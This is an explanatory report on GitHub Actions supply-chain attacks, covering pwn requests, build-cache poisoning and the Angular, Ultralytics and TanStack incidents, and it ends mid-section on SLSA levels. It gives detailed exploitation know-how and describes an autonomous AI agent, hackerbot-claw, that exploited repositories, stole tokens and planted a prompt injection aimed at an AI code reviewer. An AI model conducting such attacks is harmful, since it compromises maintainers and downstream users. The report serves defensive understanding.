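A job can also affect later ones through the machine they share. GitHub discards the runners it provides after each job, but a project can connect its own machines, called self-hosted runners, for example because it needs special hardware. If the project reuses these machines without wiping them, a program left behind by one job can spy on the next, which may have access to secrets.

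StepSecurity reports that the security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski found this weakness in PyTorch in the summer of 2023. PyTorch used the ordinary pull_request trigger, which gives code from forks a read-only token and no secrets, but these limits gave little protection because the code ran on self-hosted runners. GitHub's default rule required approval only for first-time contributors. Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) recounts that the researchers got around this rule by correcting a typo. Once PyTorch had accepted the correction, their later pull requests ran automatically.

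The researchers stole credentials from some of the runners. Stawinski's account lists the secrets that PyTorch's workflows used, which included Amazon keys for uploading files and personal access tokens for the project's automated accounts. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* reports that attackers could have inserted malicious code into PyTorch itself. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (2023) describes a similar mistake by GitHub, a misconfiguration that very probably would have let an attacker alter the base images of all its hosted runners. GitHub paid a $20,000 reward for the report.

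TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that GitHub began holding suspicious runs for approval in August 2026. But RunsOn still lists approval for first-time contributors as the default, so correcting a typo may be enough to let someone's later pull requests run without approval if the project has not chosen a stricter rule and GitHub flags nothing suspicious. GitHub advises projects that use pull_request_target to isolate any self-hosted runners from internal systems and never to reuse them.

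### hackerbot-claw, February 2026

Khan and Stawinski had to study PyTorch's workflows themselves. In February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw used AI to find and exploit weak workflows. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* identifies the software as the AI agent OpenClaw and dates the campaign to about 37 hours on 27 and 28 February. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, also includes an attack on 2 March and lists seven targets:

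| Target | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | Altered a script that checks contributions | Stole a token with write access on the sixth attempt |
| Akri, a Kubernetes project | Altered a version script and started it with a comment | Code ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Put commands in a branch name | Code probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Put commands in file names | Code probably ran |
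| Ambient Code's platform | Planted instructions for an AI code reviewer | The reviewer refused |
| Trivy | Altered an action that the workflow used | Stole a personal access token and took over the repository |
| RustPython, a version of Python | Put commands in a branch name | The runner began to execute them, but an encoding error stopped the attack |

Sharma's article gives the number of successful attacks as four, five and six in different places. Three are certain. Counting Microsoft and Datadog makes five, and counting the partial success at RustPython makes six. The main evidence for Microsoft and Datadog is an unexplained delay of more than two minutes in the logs, and Datadog also fixed its workflows within nine hours. InfoQ (2026) also reports five, but includes RustPython among them. Datadog later wrote that the campaign had validated its existing controls, which suggests that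 any code that ran there did little harm.

Trivy suffered the most damage. Nineteen minutes after the attacker's code ran, someone used the stolen token to change the repository without a pull request. The attacker then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious version of Trivy's VS Code extension to a public marketplace. The token theft led to the March attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx, although different people may have carried out the two stages.

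Expertise did not protect the victims, which included projects from Microsoft and from two companies that sell security products. Their workflows handled outsiders' contributions in similar ways. OpenSSF warned in an advisory of 1 March, which Openwall (2026) distributed two days later, that the attacker was looking for workflows that used privileged triggers, code from forks or unchecked text in commands.

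### prt-scan, March and April 2026

A campaign called prt-scan targeted far more repositories. The researcher Charlie Eriksen reported it publicly on 2 April, and Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* then traced it back to 11 March and linked six accounts to the same attacker. The attacker used the first accounts to open small batches of pull requests, apparently to test the method. The last account was two minutes old when it opened its first malicious request, and it opened more than 475 within 26 hours, which brought the campaign's total to well over 500.

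The software searched for repositories that used pull_request_target, forked them and added malicious code to a file that the tests would probably load. It then opened pull requests described as updates to the build configuration. By April, the software was adapting the code to each project's programming language, which Wiz takes as a sign that an AI model wrote it.

Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts and found that fewer than 10% succeeded. Most victims were small hobby projects that lost only a temporary GitHub token. Some lost credentials for Amazon, Cloudflare or Netlify, and the attacker compromised 106 versions of two npm packages belonging to one maintainer. Sentry, NixOS and Jina AI were among the well-known targets that blocked the attack.

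Wiz credits these projects' defences, including approval for first-time contributors and limits on which accounts could start a workflow. Crediting approval is puzzling, because GitHub's standard approval rule does not apply to pull_request_target. The projects may have added their own approval step or run their tests under the ordinary pull_request trigger.

The overall success rate probably understates how often the attack works against vulnerable projects. The attacker chose repositories because they used pull_request_target, but many of them probably used it only for safe tasks such as labelling, and so were not vulnerable to a pwn request. Even at a success rate of ten per cent, 500 attempts would compromise 50 projects, and with automation the failed attempts take the attacker little effort.

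The attacker also made mistakes that a more skilled one would avoid. The software sometimes added a file for the wrong programming language, and it tried to create new workflows with tokens that usually lacked permission to do so. In one case, it left a program running in the background that captured an Amazon secret key when a later test loaded the key, but the program missed the matching key ID, which an attacker also needs to log in.

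## How the build cache works and how it is poisoned

Pwn requests like prt-scan's also let attackers poison the build cache by leaving altered files in it for a more trusted job to run.

### Saving and restoring files

Without a cache, every new runner would have to download the project's dependencies again, so pipelines save these files at the end of one job and restore them at the start of the next. GitHub's *Dependency caching* recommends caching files that rarely change, and adds that a job should be able to recreate them if the cache is empty.

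To save files, the job packs them into a compressed archive and uploads it with two labels, a key and a version. The workflow's author defines the key, usually as the operating system followed by a hash of the lockfile, so that a changed lockfile leads to a new entry. The version is another hash, computed mainly from the paths of the saved files and the compression method, so that a job restores only an archive it can unpack. GitHub also records the branch the run belonged to, which determines which runs can restore the entry.

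GitHub's *cache action usage* gives the order in which a later job searches:

1. It looks on its own branch for an entry with exactly the same key and version.
2. Failing that, it accepts an entry whose key begins with the requested key.
3. Failing that, it tries any fallback keys listed in the workflow, which are normally shortened forms of the main key. If several entries match, it takes the newest.
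4. If its own branch has no match, it repeats the search on the default branch.

The job then downloads the archive and unpacks it onto the runner. If it found no exact match, it saves a new entry under the full key after it finishes successfully.

Partial matches save time. If a developer updates one package out of a thousand, the lockfile's hash changes and no cache entry matches the new key, but the previous entry still contains the other 999 packages.

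### Which runs share an entry

Suppose a JavaScript project has a test job and a release job that run on main and use the same cache key, "Linux-npm-" followed by the lockfile's hash. A maintainer merges a package update, which changes the hash to 7c1e (real hashes are longer). The test job finds no entry for 7c1e, so it restores the previous one, downloads the updated package and saves everything as "Linux-npm-7c1e". An hour later, the release job looks up the same key, restores the test job's files and builds the release with them.

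Runs elsewhere in the project can restore some of these entries. In the table, the pull request uses the ordinary pull_request trigger and proposes a change to main:

| Entry saved by | Release job on main | Run on branch A | Run on branch B | Pull request from a fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run on main | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A run on branch A | No | Yes | No | No |
| A pull request from a fork | No | No | No | Only reruns of the same pull request |

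Any run can restore cache files saved on main, but runs on main never restore files saved by another branch or a pull request. An outsider who opens a pull request can read main's cache but cannot add to it. Because outsiders can read the cache, GitHub warns against keeping passwords in it. A release run started from a tag can also restore files from main's cache, but not files saved by a different tag.

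Sources disagree about how firm these boundaries are. Woodruff (2025) argued in the conference talk *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* that the runner computes the branch name as part of the key, which would let branches overwrite each other's entries. Any pull request could then poison a release. But Khan, in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, found that GitHub's server enforces the boundary between branches, and GitHub's documentation agrees. Khan's account seems more reliable because Khan tested the cache service by sending it requests directly.

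### Why a trusted job ran a stranger's files

The cache rules treat everything that runs on main as equally trustworthy. Until June 2026, when GitHub limited pull_request_target jobs to reading the cache, these jobs could save files where a release job would look for them.

Khan discovered the danger while writing a tool to find workflows open to pwn requests. The tool kept flagging workflows with a read-only token and no secrets. These looked like false alarms until Khan realised that the workflows could write to the cache.

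A job sets the key and version of each cache entry it saves, and in Khan's tests the service accepted any text for either. The hash in "Linux-npm-7c1e" comes from the lockfile, and GitHub does not compare it with the contents of the archive. Code in the test job could therefore save any archive under the key that the release job would later request.

Maintainers set the repository token's rights in the workflow file's permissions block, but GitHub confirmed in a 2026 discussion with users that this block does not limit the separate credential for the cache. Even a job with no caching step receives the cache credential, so a maintainer reading the workflow file would see no sign that the job has access to the cache.

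Unpacking a cache entry can change files that the workflow never meant to cache. A workflow has to name the folder it caches, but when Khan (2024) examined the caching code, it did not check whether the archive contained anything else. In *Cacheract*, Khan reports that an archive can overwrite any file that the runner's user account is allowed to change, including build scripts and package.json, which lists a JavaScript project's dependencies and install scripts. A lockfile gives little protection against this because it records the hashes of packages, not of the project's own scripts. GitHub's documentation now warns that cache contents are "not signed or verified".

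Jobs with different levels of trust share one cache. According to GitHub's documentation, sharing depends on the branch or tag, "not on the identity of the workflow or job". A job that checks the formatting of strangers' code and a job that publishes releases could both write to the main branch's cache, so a weakness in any workflow on that branch put the release at risk.

A malicious dependency can exploit the same properties. If a test job on main installs one, the package's code can use the cache credential to pass malware to the release job, even though the test job has no secrets. Projects that never run outsiders' pull requests are therefore also at risk. The June 2026 change does not prevent this, because GitHub still lets runs triggered by a push to main write to the cache.

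### The first Angular test, March 2024

The main obstacle for an attacker is that nobody can change an existing cache entry. Deleting one requires a permission that a read-only token lacks. The attacker must therefore save the poisoned entry before a genuine one exists, or wait for the genuine one to disappear.

An attacker can sometimes save a poisoned entry before the legitimate job saves its own, because cache keys are predictable. A pull request that updates a dependency makes the new lockfile public, so anyone can compute the hash used in the key before a maintainer merges the change. Fallback keys also help the attacker, since the release job may restore a recent entry that matches only the first part of the key.

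Otherwise the attacker needs GitHub to remove the genuine entry. GitHub deletes entries that no job has used for seven days. It also limits each repository's cache to 10 GB by default and, when the cache exceeds this, removes the least recently used entries, a process called eviction. An attacker who can write to the cache can therefore fill it with junk until GitHub evicts the genuine entries and their keys become free.

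In early 2024, eviction usually happened about once a day, while a job might last only a few minutes. If the cache credential had expired when its job ended, an attacker would have had to keep a job running suspiciously long or break in repeatedly. But Khan found that the credential remained valid for six hours, even after the job ended, so someone who stole it could fill the cache, wait for the eviction and then save the poisoned entries.

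Khan tested this on Angular, Google's framework for building web applications. Angular had a pull_request_target workflow that ran browser tests on strangers' code. The workflow's repository token was read-only, and its only secret was a password for the testing service. Khan thinks Google had probably accepted the small risk of losing that password.

Khan reported the problem on 5 March 2024. Google could not reproduce it in a copy of the repository and gave Khan permission to test it on the real one. On 9 March, Khan filled the cache and replaced an entry with an archive that contained an altered package.json. Other workflows, including one that ran on a schedule, restored the archive and ran the commands Khan had added. The altered file was several days out of date and no longer matched the project's lockfile, so Angular's builds failed. Khan told Google which entries to delete and stopped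 testing.

The test showed that code from a stranger's pull request could reach more trusted workflows through the cache. Khan argued that an attacker could also obtain the keys for publishing Angular's documentation websites, but did not alter the sites. Google paid $1,000 but did not treat the report as a supply-chain compromise, because only the documentation sites were affected.

Khan found the same weakness in several other projects. Khan earned $3,000 for reporting it in Mozilla's repository for its web developer documentation and $2,000 for reporting it in Besu, a program for running the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In Besu's case, an attacker could have published malicious container images. In a project of the security company Chainguard, a locked-down workflow ran strangers' code, and a separate release workflow restored cached files and had access to the key for signing releases.

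### GitHub's first response

Khan had also reported the six-hour lifetime to GitHub. GitHub confirmed the findings but replied that they did not present a significant security risk and that the cache was working as intended. It argued that an attacker had to steal the credential first and could already misuse it then, so the remaining hours only gave the attacker more time. GitHub said it might shorten the lifetime later but had no plans to announce.

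Khan accepted that the attack did not technically cross a security boundary, but replied that the severity of a weakness also depends on how likely an attacker is to succeed and to go unnoticed. Without the extra hours, an attacker would have to exploit the workflow several times or make a job run unusually long, and a maintainer might notice either. Khan also thought GitHub should make the caching code unpack only the files a workflow had asked for, but conceded that GitHub might find this hard to change because some developers may rely on the existing behaviour.

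GitHub was right that poisoning the cache requires an earlier mistake, usually in a workflow the project wrote itself. But its answer covered only what the attacker could do with the first job. Maintainers had deliberately made such jobs almost useless to an attacker, and they could not tell from the workflow file that the jobs could affect a release.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Seven months after Khan published the technique, attackers used it against Ultralytics, a Python library for detecting objects in images. Woodruff puts its downloads from PyPI at about 68 million.

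Ultralytics had a pull_request_target workflow that corrected the formatting of proposed changes. The workflow used an Ultralytics action that was open to script injection through the pull request's branch name. In December 2024 an attacker exploited this and stole the cache credential, the repository token, an access token for the project's automated account and an old PyPI token. The attacker then poisoned the cache of Python packages that the release workflow used.

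GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* points out that the attackers could write to the repository but, instead of using this access directly, took the pipeline's secrets and poisoned the cache. They may have avoided a malicious commit because it would have been visible in the project's history. However, Woodruff found in that history that someone had removed a check on who could start a release, and presumes that the attacker did this through the automated account.

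Citing PyPI's internal logs, Gooding (2024) reports in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that version 8.3.41 appeared on 4 December at 20:51 UTC and was removed about 12 hours later. It contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. One user reported that their processor was running at full load after the update, and others noticed that the package differed from the code on GitHub.

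The maintainers then released version 8.3.42, which according to Khan still contained the malware. It was available for one hour. The maintainers could not have found the malware by inspecting their source code, because it was in the cache.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how investigators narrowed down the cause. Ultralytics used trusted publishing, so each release had a provenance attestation. The attestations for the first two malicious releases showed that they came from the project's own workflow, which ruled out an upload with a stolen token. The malicious code therefore had to be in the repository or enter during the build, and Khan traced it to the cache.

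About 36 hours later, the attacker published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, using the old PyPI token, which the project no longer needed but had never revoked. These releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, so investigators could tell that the attacker had uploaded them directly. PyPI expects this second method to become less effective once installation tools check for missing attestations. Such a check would not have stopped the releases that came through the poisoned cache.

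Glenn Jocher, the chief executive of Ultralytics, called the attack sophisticated and wrote that it had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. Woodruff, whose company had helped PyPI build the system, disagreed on both points. The workflow had produced valid attestations with the right workflow and commit, and PyPI had verified them correctly, but an attestation does not show whether the workflow also used files from elsewhere. As for sophistication, the attacker used a ready-made script against a publicly known weakness, and the same action had the same kind of flaw earlier that year.

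Khan's article included working scripts, so publishing it probably made such attacks easier. It also warned maintainers about workflows that most of them considered safe, at a time when GitHub did not intend to change the cache. Woodruff thought Ultralytics had been very lucky that the attacker installed only a mining program. Malware that stole passwords would not have overloaded anyone's processor, so users might have taken much longer to notice it.

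### How GitHub changed the cache

In late 2024, GitHub stopped accepting cache entries from jobs that had already ended, although the credential remains valid for six hours. Attackers now have to do everything while a job is running, which helps defenders because a job that takes an hour instead of two minutes looks suspicious.

It is unclear whether this change took effect before the attack on Ultralytics on 4 December. Khan dates it to November in an article published that December, but a later article gives the date as November or December.

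The next change was a move to a new storage system, which GitHub (2024) announced would begin on 1 February 2025. GitHub (2025) scheduled the old service's shutdown for 15 April. According to Khan, in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, the move made little difference to the danger. The new system rejects versions that do not have the form of a hash, but a job can still choose which hash to send. It also gave attackers a small advantage by treating every key as a possible prefix of a longer one. An attacker who cannot replace an entry can save another with a slightly longer key, and jobs will restore it if the original disappears.

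A change to eviction helped attackers much more. In September, GitHub announced that from November it would check the size of each cache every hour instead of every 24 hours (*New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy*, 2025). On 20 November, it began selling storage beyond the free 10 GB and said that excess entries would be removed automatically (GitHub, 2025). Khan reports that GitHub now evicts these entries immediately, so an attacker can fill the cache, force out the genuine entries and replace them within a single run.

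GitHub does not promise immediate removal in its notices, and if it checks hourly, an attacker could still wait most of an hour. Either way, the maximum wait fell from a day to an hour or less. In the next test, Khan poisoned the cache while the job was still running, which supports the shorter estimate.

GitHub's two main changes partly cancelled each other out. The first took away the hours that attackers used to spend waiting for eviction, and the second, a year later, removed most of the need to wait. Paying for a larger cache gives customers little protection, because an attacker can add more junk data to fill it.

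### The second Angular test, December 2025

On 10 December 2025, the Angular team added a workflow to the repository for its shared development tools. The workflow existed only for testing and printed information about each pull request, such as its branch name. It used the pull_request_target trigger and was open to script injection through the branch name. Khan's scanning software flagged it, and Khan reported it to Google the next day. Google disabled the workflow on 12 December.

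The workflow had a read-only token and no secrets. But another workflow in the same repository ran on a schedule, restored cached packages and held a personal access token for angular-robot, the account that proposes updates to Angular's dependencies. Khan used the branch name to run code in the first workflow, filled the cache and replaced the entries that the scheduled workflow would request. The next day, the scheduled workflow restored the poisoned files and sent Khan the token.

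This workflow followed good practice by installing the exact versions in its lockfile and pinning the action that set up its tools to a commit hash. Neither measure helped, because both apply to what a workflow downloads from outside, and the altered files came from the project's own cache.

The stolen token could add labels in Angular's main repository but could not change the code there. To qualify for Google's highest awards, Khan had to show that an attacker could have gone further, and set out the remaining steps without carrying them out:

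1. The attacker waits until angular-robot proposes a new version of an action and a maintainer approves the proposal.
2. Before anyone merges it, the attacker uses the token to replace the new commit hash with that of a malicious commit. Angular normally cancels approvals when a pull request changes, but it made an exception for this account.
3. A maintainer merges the pull request without checking the hash, and the malicious action runs in Angular's main pipeline.
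4. The action steals the private key of another automation account, which has administrator rights.
5. The attacker uses that key to switch off the protection of the main branch and adds malicious code to Angular.

These steps depend on a maintainer overlooking the changed hash. That is plausible, since few people compare a long hash with the official release, but it is the least certain part of the argument. Khan had shown the settings that would make the other steps possible, including the exception for the robot account and the second account's permissions.

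Google found the argument convincing, and in January 2026 it paid $31,337 and classified the report as a supply-chain compromise of one of its most important open-source projects. The first report had earned about a thirtieth of that, although it used the same basic method. Khan had stopped in 2024 after the builds broke, and later regretted not looking for weaknesses in the repositories around Angular.

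The faulty workflow existed for about two days, and in that time automated scanning found it and Khan used it to steal a token. Khan published the details in March 2026. About ten weeks later, attackers used cache poisoning against TanStack.

### What an investigator can find afterwards

An investigator who suspects a poisoned cache may find little evidence. The source code is clean, GitHub has already deleted the runner, and the run logs can look normal. If GitHub has suspended the attacker's account, the pull request that started the attack may have disappeared. GitHub may also have evicted the poisoned entry, as it does with any cache entry that jobs stop using.

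trackr.live's *GitHub Logs the Workflow Run, Not the Cache Write* adds that GitHub's audit log, where companies normally look for suspicious activity, does not record when a job saves or restores a cache entry. The standard caching action prints a line in the job's own log, but GitHub deletes these logs after a time. An attacker who writes to the cache directly with a stolen credential does not use that action, so there may be no such line at all.

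GitHub lists a repository's current cache entries, with each one's key, branch and size and the times a job created and last used it. The list does not show which workflow saved an entry, so one that an outsider's code saved in main's scope appears under main like any other. To notice a change, a team has to store copies of the list regularly and compare them.

A sudden change in a cache entry's size can reveal an attack. In the first Angular test, genuine entries were as large as 611 MB, while Khan's replacements were 5.7 KB. A more careful attacker could add the malware to a copy of the genuine files, and the size would hardly change.

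The published package does not reveal much either. Khan demonstrated this by building a small program twice from the same commit, once with a poisoned cache. Both builds received valid attestations. The program was written to print a greeting, but the poisoned build printed something else. A user could have discovered this only by running or taking apart the finished program. The workflow used a standard action for the Go language that turns on caching by default, so a maintainer could make the same mistake without choosing to use a cache.

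SLSA is a public standard that grades how well a build resists tampering. To reach its third level, a build system must prevent one build from poisoning another's cache, and a build must produce the same result with or without the cache. Khan concluded in 2024 that GitHub release builds that use caching could not meet this level, even if they had valid attestations and did everything else correctly.

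Khan's warning that an attack could leave almost no evidence applies to a careful attacker. The Ultralytics attack left more evidence: an easily noticed mining program, a package that visibly differed from its source code, and attestations that identified the workflow and commit. Without the attestations, investigators would have had to consider that someone had stolen a publishing token and bypassed the pipeline. If a maintainer suspects token theft and replaces every token but leaves the poisoned cache entry in place, the next release can contain the malware again. The entry can remain in the cache for months if a scheduled job restores it at least once a week, because it then never reaches the seven-day limit.

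## The TanStack attack: from a poisoned cache to validly signed packages

TanStack's release workflow used trusted publishing, so it did not need a stored npm token that an attacker could steal. But on 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes, all with valid provenance attestations. The attacker got in through a pull request and reached the release workflow through the build cache, much as Khan did at Angular five months earlier. Most of the packages belong to TanStack Router, which handles navigation between the pages of a web application. One of them, react-router, is downloaded 12.7 million times a week, according to VentureBeat.

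### 10 to 12 May 2026

TanStack maintainer Tanner Linsley published a post-mortem on the day of the attack. Most of the times below come from that post-mortem, as reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* gives the times of the attacker's first attempt and of the repairs.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May, 17:16 | The attacker forks TanStack's router repository and names the copy "configuration" |
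| 10 May, 23:29 | The attacker commits a malicious file of about 30,000 lines to the fork |
| 11 May, 00:26 to 01:05 | The attacker creates a branch, pushes to it three times and deletes it |
| 10:49 | The attacker opens pull request 7378, "WIP: simplify history build" |
| 11:11 | The malicious file reaches the pull request, and TanStack's bundle-size workflow runs it |
| 11:29 | The workflow run saves a poisoned cache entry of 1.1 GB under the main branch |
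| 11:31 | The attacker removes every change from the pull request, closes it and deletes the branch |
| 19:15 | A release run starts and restores the poisoned entry |
| 19:16 | A second release run starts and does the same |
| 19:20 | npm receives the first malicious version of each package |
| 19:26 | npm receives the second malicious version of each package |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack on GitHub |
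| 22:02 | TanStack changes the bundle-size workflow's trigger |
| 22:57 | TanStack changes the cache key |
| 12 May, 08:12 | TanStack turns off caching in its shared setup |

The new name kept the fork out of searches for copies of the router repository. The attacker listed the malicious commit's author as "claude", with a made-up GitHub address unconnected to Anthropic's model.

The bundle-size workflow measured how a proposed change would affect how much code users' browsers have to download. This dangerous workflow used pull_request_target, so it ran on the stranger's code without anyone's approval. TanStack's ordinary test workflow, which could have done little harm, used pull_request and never ran because it was waiting for a maintainer to approve a first-time contributor.

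SafeDep counts at least eight pushes in two attempts and writes that each one triggered the workflow. That is doubtful for the first attempt, because the trigger requires an open pull request and SafeDep lists none before 10:49. One of the three early pushes also had the same commit hash as TanStack's main branch at the time, so it contained no malicious code. The attacker may only have been preparing the branch.

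After 11:31 the attacker only had to wait for a release. The pull request now showed no changed files, so a maintainer would have seen an abandoned, empty proposal. The next release run started almost eight hours later. Linsley says it started because a harmless fix was merged, but also lists the run as a fourth attempt, so a maintainer may have been rerunning an earlier release that had failed. The result would have been the same either way, because the malicious files came from the cache, not the commit.

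*TanStack Compromised* (Carta, 2026) gives a quite different timeline, with the pull request at about 19:14 and the poisoning at about 19:20. On that timeline, the attacker would have poisoned the cache after both release runs had started, leaving little time for the runs to restore it. Linsley and SafeDep's version is more credible because both took their times from GitHub's records and agree on 10:49.

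Carta also writes that on 16 April, 25 days before the attack, Depi, a scanner from Carta's company, had traced the whole route from the pull request to the release. The company warned its clients, but Carta does not mention a warning to TanStack.

### Why separating the jobs did not help

TanStack's bundle-size workflow was split into two jobs to limit the risk of running strangers' code. The first job built the proposed code and measured it. It had a read-only repository token and was set not to save that token to disk. The second job ran only TanStack's own code. It received the measurements from the first job as text and posted them as a comment on the pull request. A note in the workflow file explained this arrangement.

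As intended, this kept the stranger's code from changing the repository or posting comments. But, as Linsley writes, the author had missed that the permissions block does not limit writing to the cache, and that a pull_request_target run shares the main branch's cache. Khan had described both facts in 2024.

The caching was also easy to miss in the workflow file, because it happened inside a shared action that the "Setup Tools" step loaded from another TanStack repository. The release workflow loaded the same action, so both workflows computed the same cache key from the lockfile. Merging a dependency update during the eight-hour wait would have changed the key, but probably would not have stopped the attack, because the action also had a fallback key that matched the newest entry for the same operating system.

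Accounts differ on how the poisoned files got into the cache. According to Linsley, the malicious code altered the folder of downloaded packages, and the standard caching action saved that folder when the job ended. Carta writes that the code replaced a different action's clean-up script and used the cache credential to overwrite the existing entry. GitHub does not let anyone overwrite a cache entry, so in either case the key must have been free or the attacker must first have forced the old entry out.

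### How trusted publishing let the malware through

Before a project can use trusted publishing, a maintainer tells the registry which workflow may publish the package. According to npm's documentation, the maintainer does this on npm by entering the owner, the repository and the workflow file. The maintainer can also name a GitHub environment, a group of settings that can require a person's approval before a job runs. Each release then follows the same steps as a job logging in to a cloud provider. A program in the job requests an OIDC token, and npm compares the token's contents with the maintainer's settings. If they match, npm returns a short-lived token, which the program uses to upload the package.

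In a normal release, npm's command-line tool obtains an OIDC token and uploads the packages. In the TanStack attack, the release job restored the poisoned folder and ran malware that did both itself. Every check succeeded because every statement in the token was true. The run belonged to TanStack's repository and to its release workflow on the main branch, and a maintainer's action had started it.

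The malware also broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step and both runs failed. npm still accepted the packages, because the token identifies the run but not the step or program that requested it, and npm does not check whether the tests passed. Linsley concluded that, once a project has set up trusted publishing, any code in the workflow can get permission to publish.

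When GitHub (2025) launched trusted publishing for npm, it promised credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused", and npm's documentation still contains a similar promise. A stolen token soon expires, which prevents an attacker from saving it for later. Expiry did not stop this attack because the malware published packages from the runner itself, less than five minutes after the first run started.

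Linsley's post-mortem gives two different accounts of how the malware got the token. In the timeline, the malware requests a new token using the job's permission, but in the analysis of the cause, it reads one from the runner's memory with a script copied from the tj-actions attack of March 2025. The malware may have been able to do both. Protecting the runner's memory would not stop malware that can request a token.

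SafeDep concluded that the attacker published the packages with a different credential, a GitHub OAuth token, which lets a program act for a GitHub user. It had found the token in a commit on the attacker's fork. But according to the official advisory, which Corgea's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* reproduces under the catalogue number CVE-2026-45321, the uploads used TanStack's genuine trusted-publishing connection. The timing also counts against SafeDep's conclusion, since the commit appeared at 19:50, more than twenty minutes after the last upload. The attacker may well have stolen such a token too, but probably didn't use it to publish the packages.

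The advisory adds that the attacker did not modify the publishing workflow. The post-mortem's statement that the workflow "was not compromised" is misleading if it suggests that the release runs were clean, because only the workflow file was clean.

### Detection and repair

The 84 versions contained the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which stole credentials from the machines that installed them and spread to the victims' own packages. The malicious versions listed an extra optional dependency, which was a commit in a fork of TanStack's repository. It seemed to come from TanStack's own repository because GitHub makes a fork's commits available through the original repository's address. The dependency started the malware and then, by design, failed to install, so npm discarded it without leaving a trace in the folder of installed packages.

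TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases. Linsley's timeline credits a researcher with the username carlini, who opened a GitHub report at about 19:50 with a full analysis and 14 of the 42 package names, but the summary of the same post-mortem credits Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, writes that StepSecurity's scanner detected the attack and that the company has received official credit. Several people probably found it independently, since the security company Socket also phoned Linsley to confirm the attack soon after the team started responding.

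The maintainers began work at about 20:00. They first revoked the rest of the team's write access to the code, in case the attacker had infected someone's computer, and then checked all 295 TanStack packages. They could not remove most of the malicious versions, because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on. They could only mark the versions as deprecated, which warns users but does not prevent installation, and wait for npm to delete them. Linsley estimates that this rule kept the malware available to install for hours longer.

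By about 21:30 the team had traced the attack to the bundle-size workflow and deleted every cache entry in TanStack's repositories. According to SafeDep, three repairs followed:

- The team switched the bundle-size workflow to the ordinary pull_request trigger, so that a stranger's run could no longer write to the main branch's cache. The workflow also lost the access it needed to post comments, so that part had to change as well.
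- They added a suffix to the cache key, so that release runs would no longer look for entries under the old one.
- The next morning they turned off caching in the shared setup action, and each build had to download its packages again.

The second repair was needed only if some poisoned entries might have survived the deletion. The team apparently could not rule this out, since Linsley's list of open questions includes whether the attacker had also poisoned a separate cache of npm packages.

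Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack later considered accepting pull requests by invitation only. Its maintainers were divided because many contributors start with an unsolicited pull request and some later become maintainers. Masiero adds that TanStack conceded the rule would not have stopped this attack, which is hard to understand because the attack began with an outsider's pull request.

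InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) calls the attack sophisticated, but Linsley wrote that the attacker had only recombined published research. The copied script still contained a comment crediting its source, which made the script easier to recognise. Linsley also considered TanStack lucky that the malware broke the tests, because the failures drew attention to it. A more careful attacker might have published unnoticed for hours longer.

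### What a provenance attestation proves

With trusted publishing on GitHub, npm's command-line tool normally creates a provenance attestation for each public package through Sigstore, a free public signing service. npm's *Generating provenance statements* explains that Sigstore's certificate authority checks the run's OIDC token and issues a short-lived certificate containing the build details. The tool uses the certificate to sign a statement about the package, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Maintainers don't have to keep a signing key.

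The TanStack malware contained its own code for requesting a certificate and signing such a statement. Kurmi published part of the attestation for one malicious version, which correctly lists TanStack's repository, the release workflow, the main branch, a GitHub-hosted runner and the address of the exact run. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the standard of the same name, writes that nobody could have distinguished these attestations from those of genuine packages.

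A valid attestation shows that a program holding a certain run's identity signed exactly this package. An outsider cannot obtain one for TanStack's repository by copying the package or registering a similar name. But the attestation is silent on several things that a user might assume it covers:

- **Other inputs.** The commit is on record, but the build may also have used files from a cache.
- **The step that published.** The malware and the workflow's publishing step had the same identity.
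- **The outcome of the run.** A run that failed its tests can produce a valid attestation.
- **Whether the code is safe.** npm's documentation states that provenance does not guarantee a package free of malicious code.

Users could have noticed some of this by other means. Kurmi compared a clean and a malicious version of one package and found that it had grown from 101 files to 124, and from 190 KB to 905 KB as a download. The largest addition was a 2.3 MB file in a place that the package's own settings excluded from releases. Rebuilding the package from source on a separate machine, without access to TanStack's cache, would have produced a different result. SLSA recommends such rebuilds, but they work as a check only if a clean build always produces the same files.

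SLSA also suggests an alarm for packages that appear during a failed run, and estimates that one would have exposed this attack within minutes. Standard tools for checking provenance ignore the run's outcome. The alarm takes little effort to add, but it would have worked at TanStack because the malware happened to break the tests, so it can't be relied on against a more careful attacker.

### Whether the packages deserved "SLSA Level 3"

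Kurmi's report described the malicious packages as having "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations", and VentureBeat and others repeated the label. The label implied that a release could meet the highest level of SLSA's build standard and still contain malware from a poisoned cache.

The three levels, in outline, require the following:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists and describes how the package was built |
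| 2 | A hosted build platform produces the provenance and signs it |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach |

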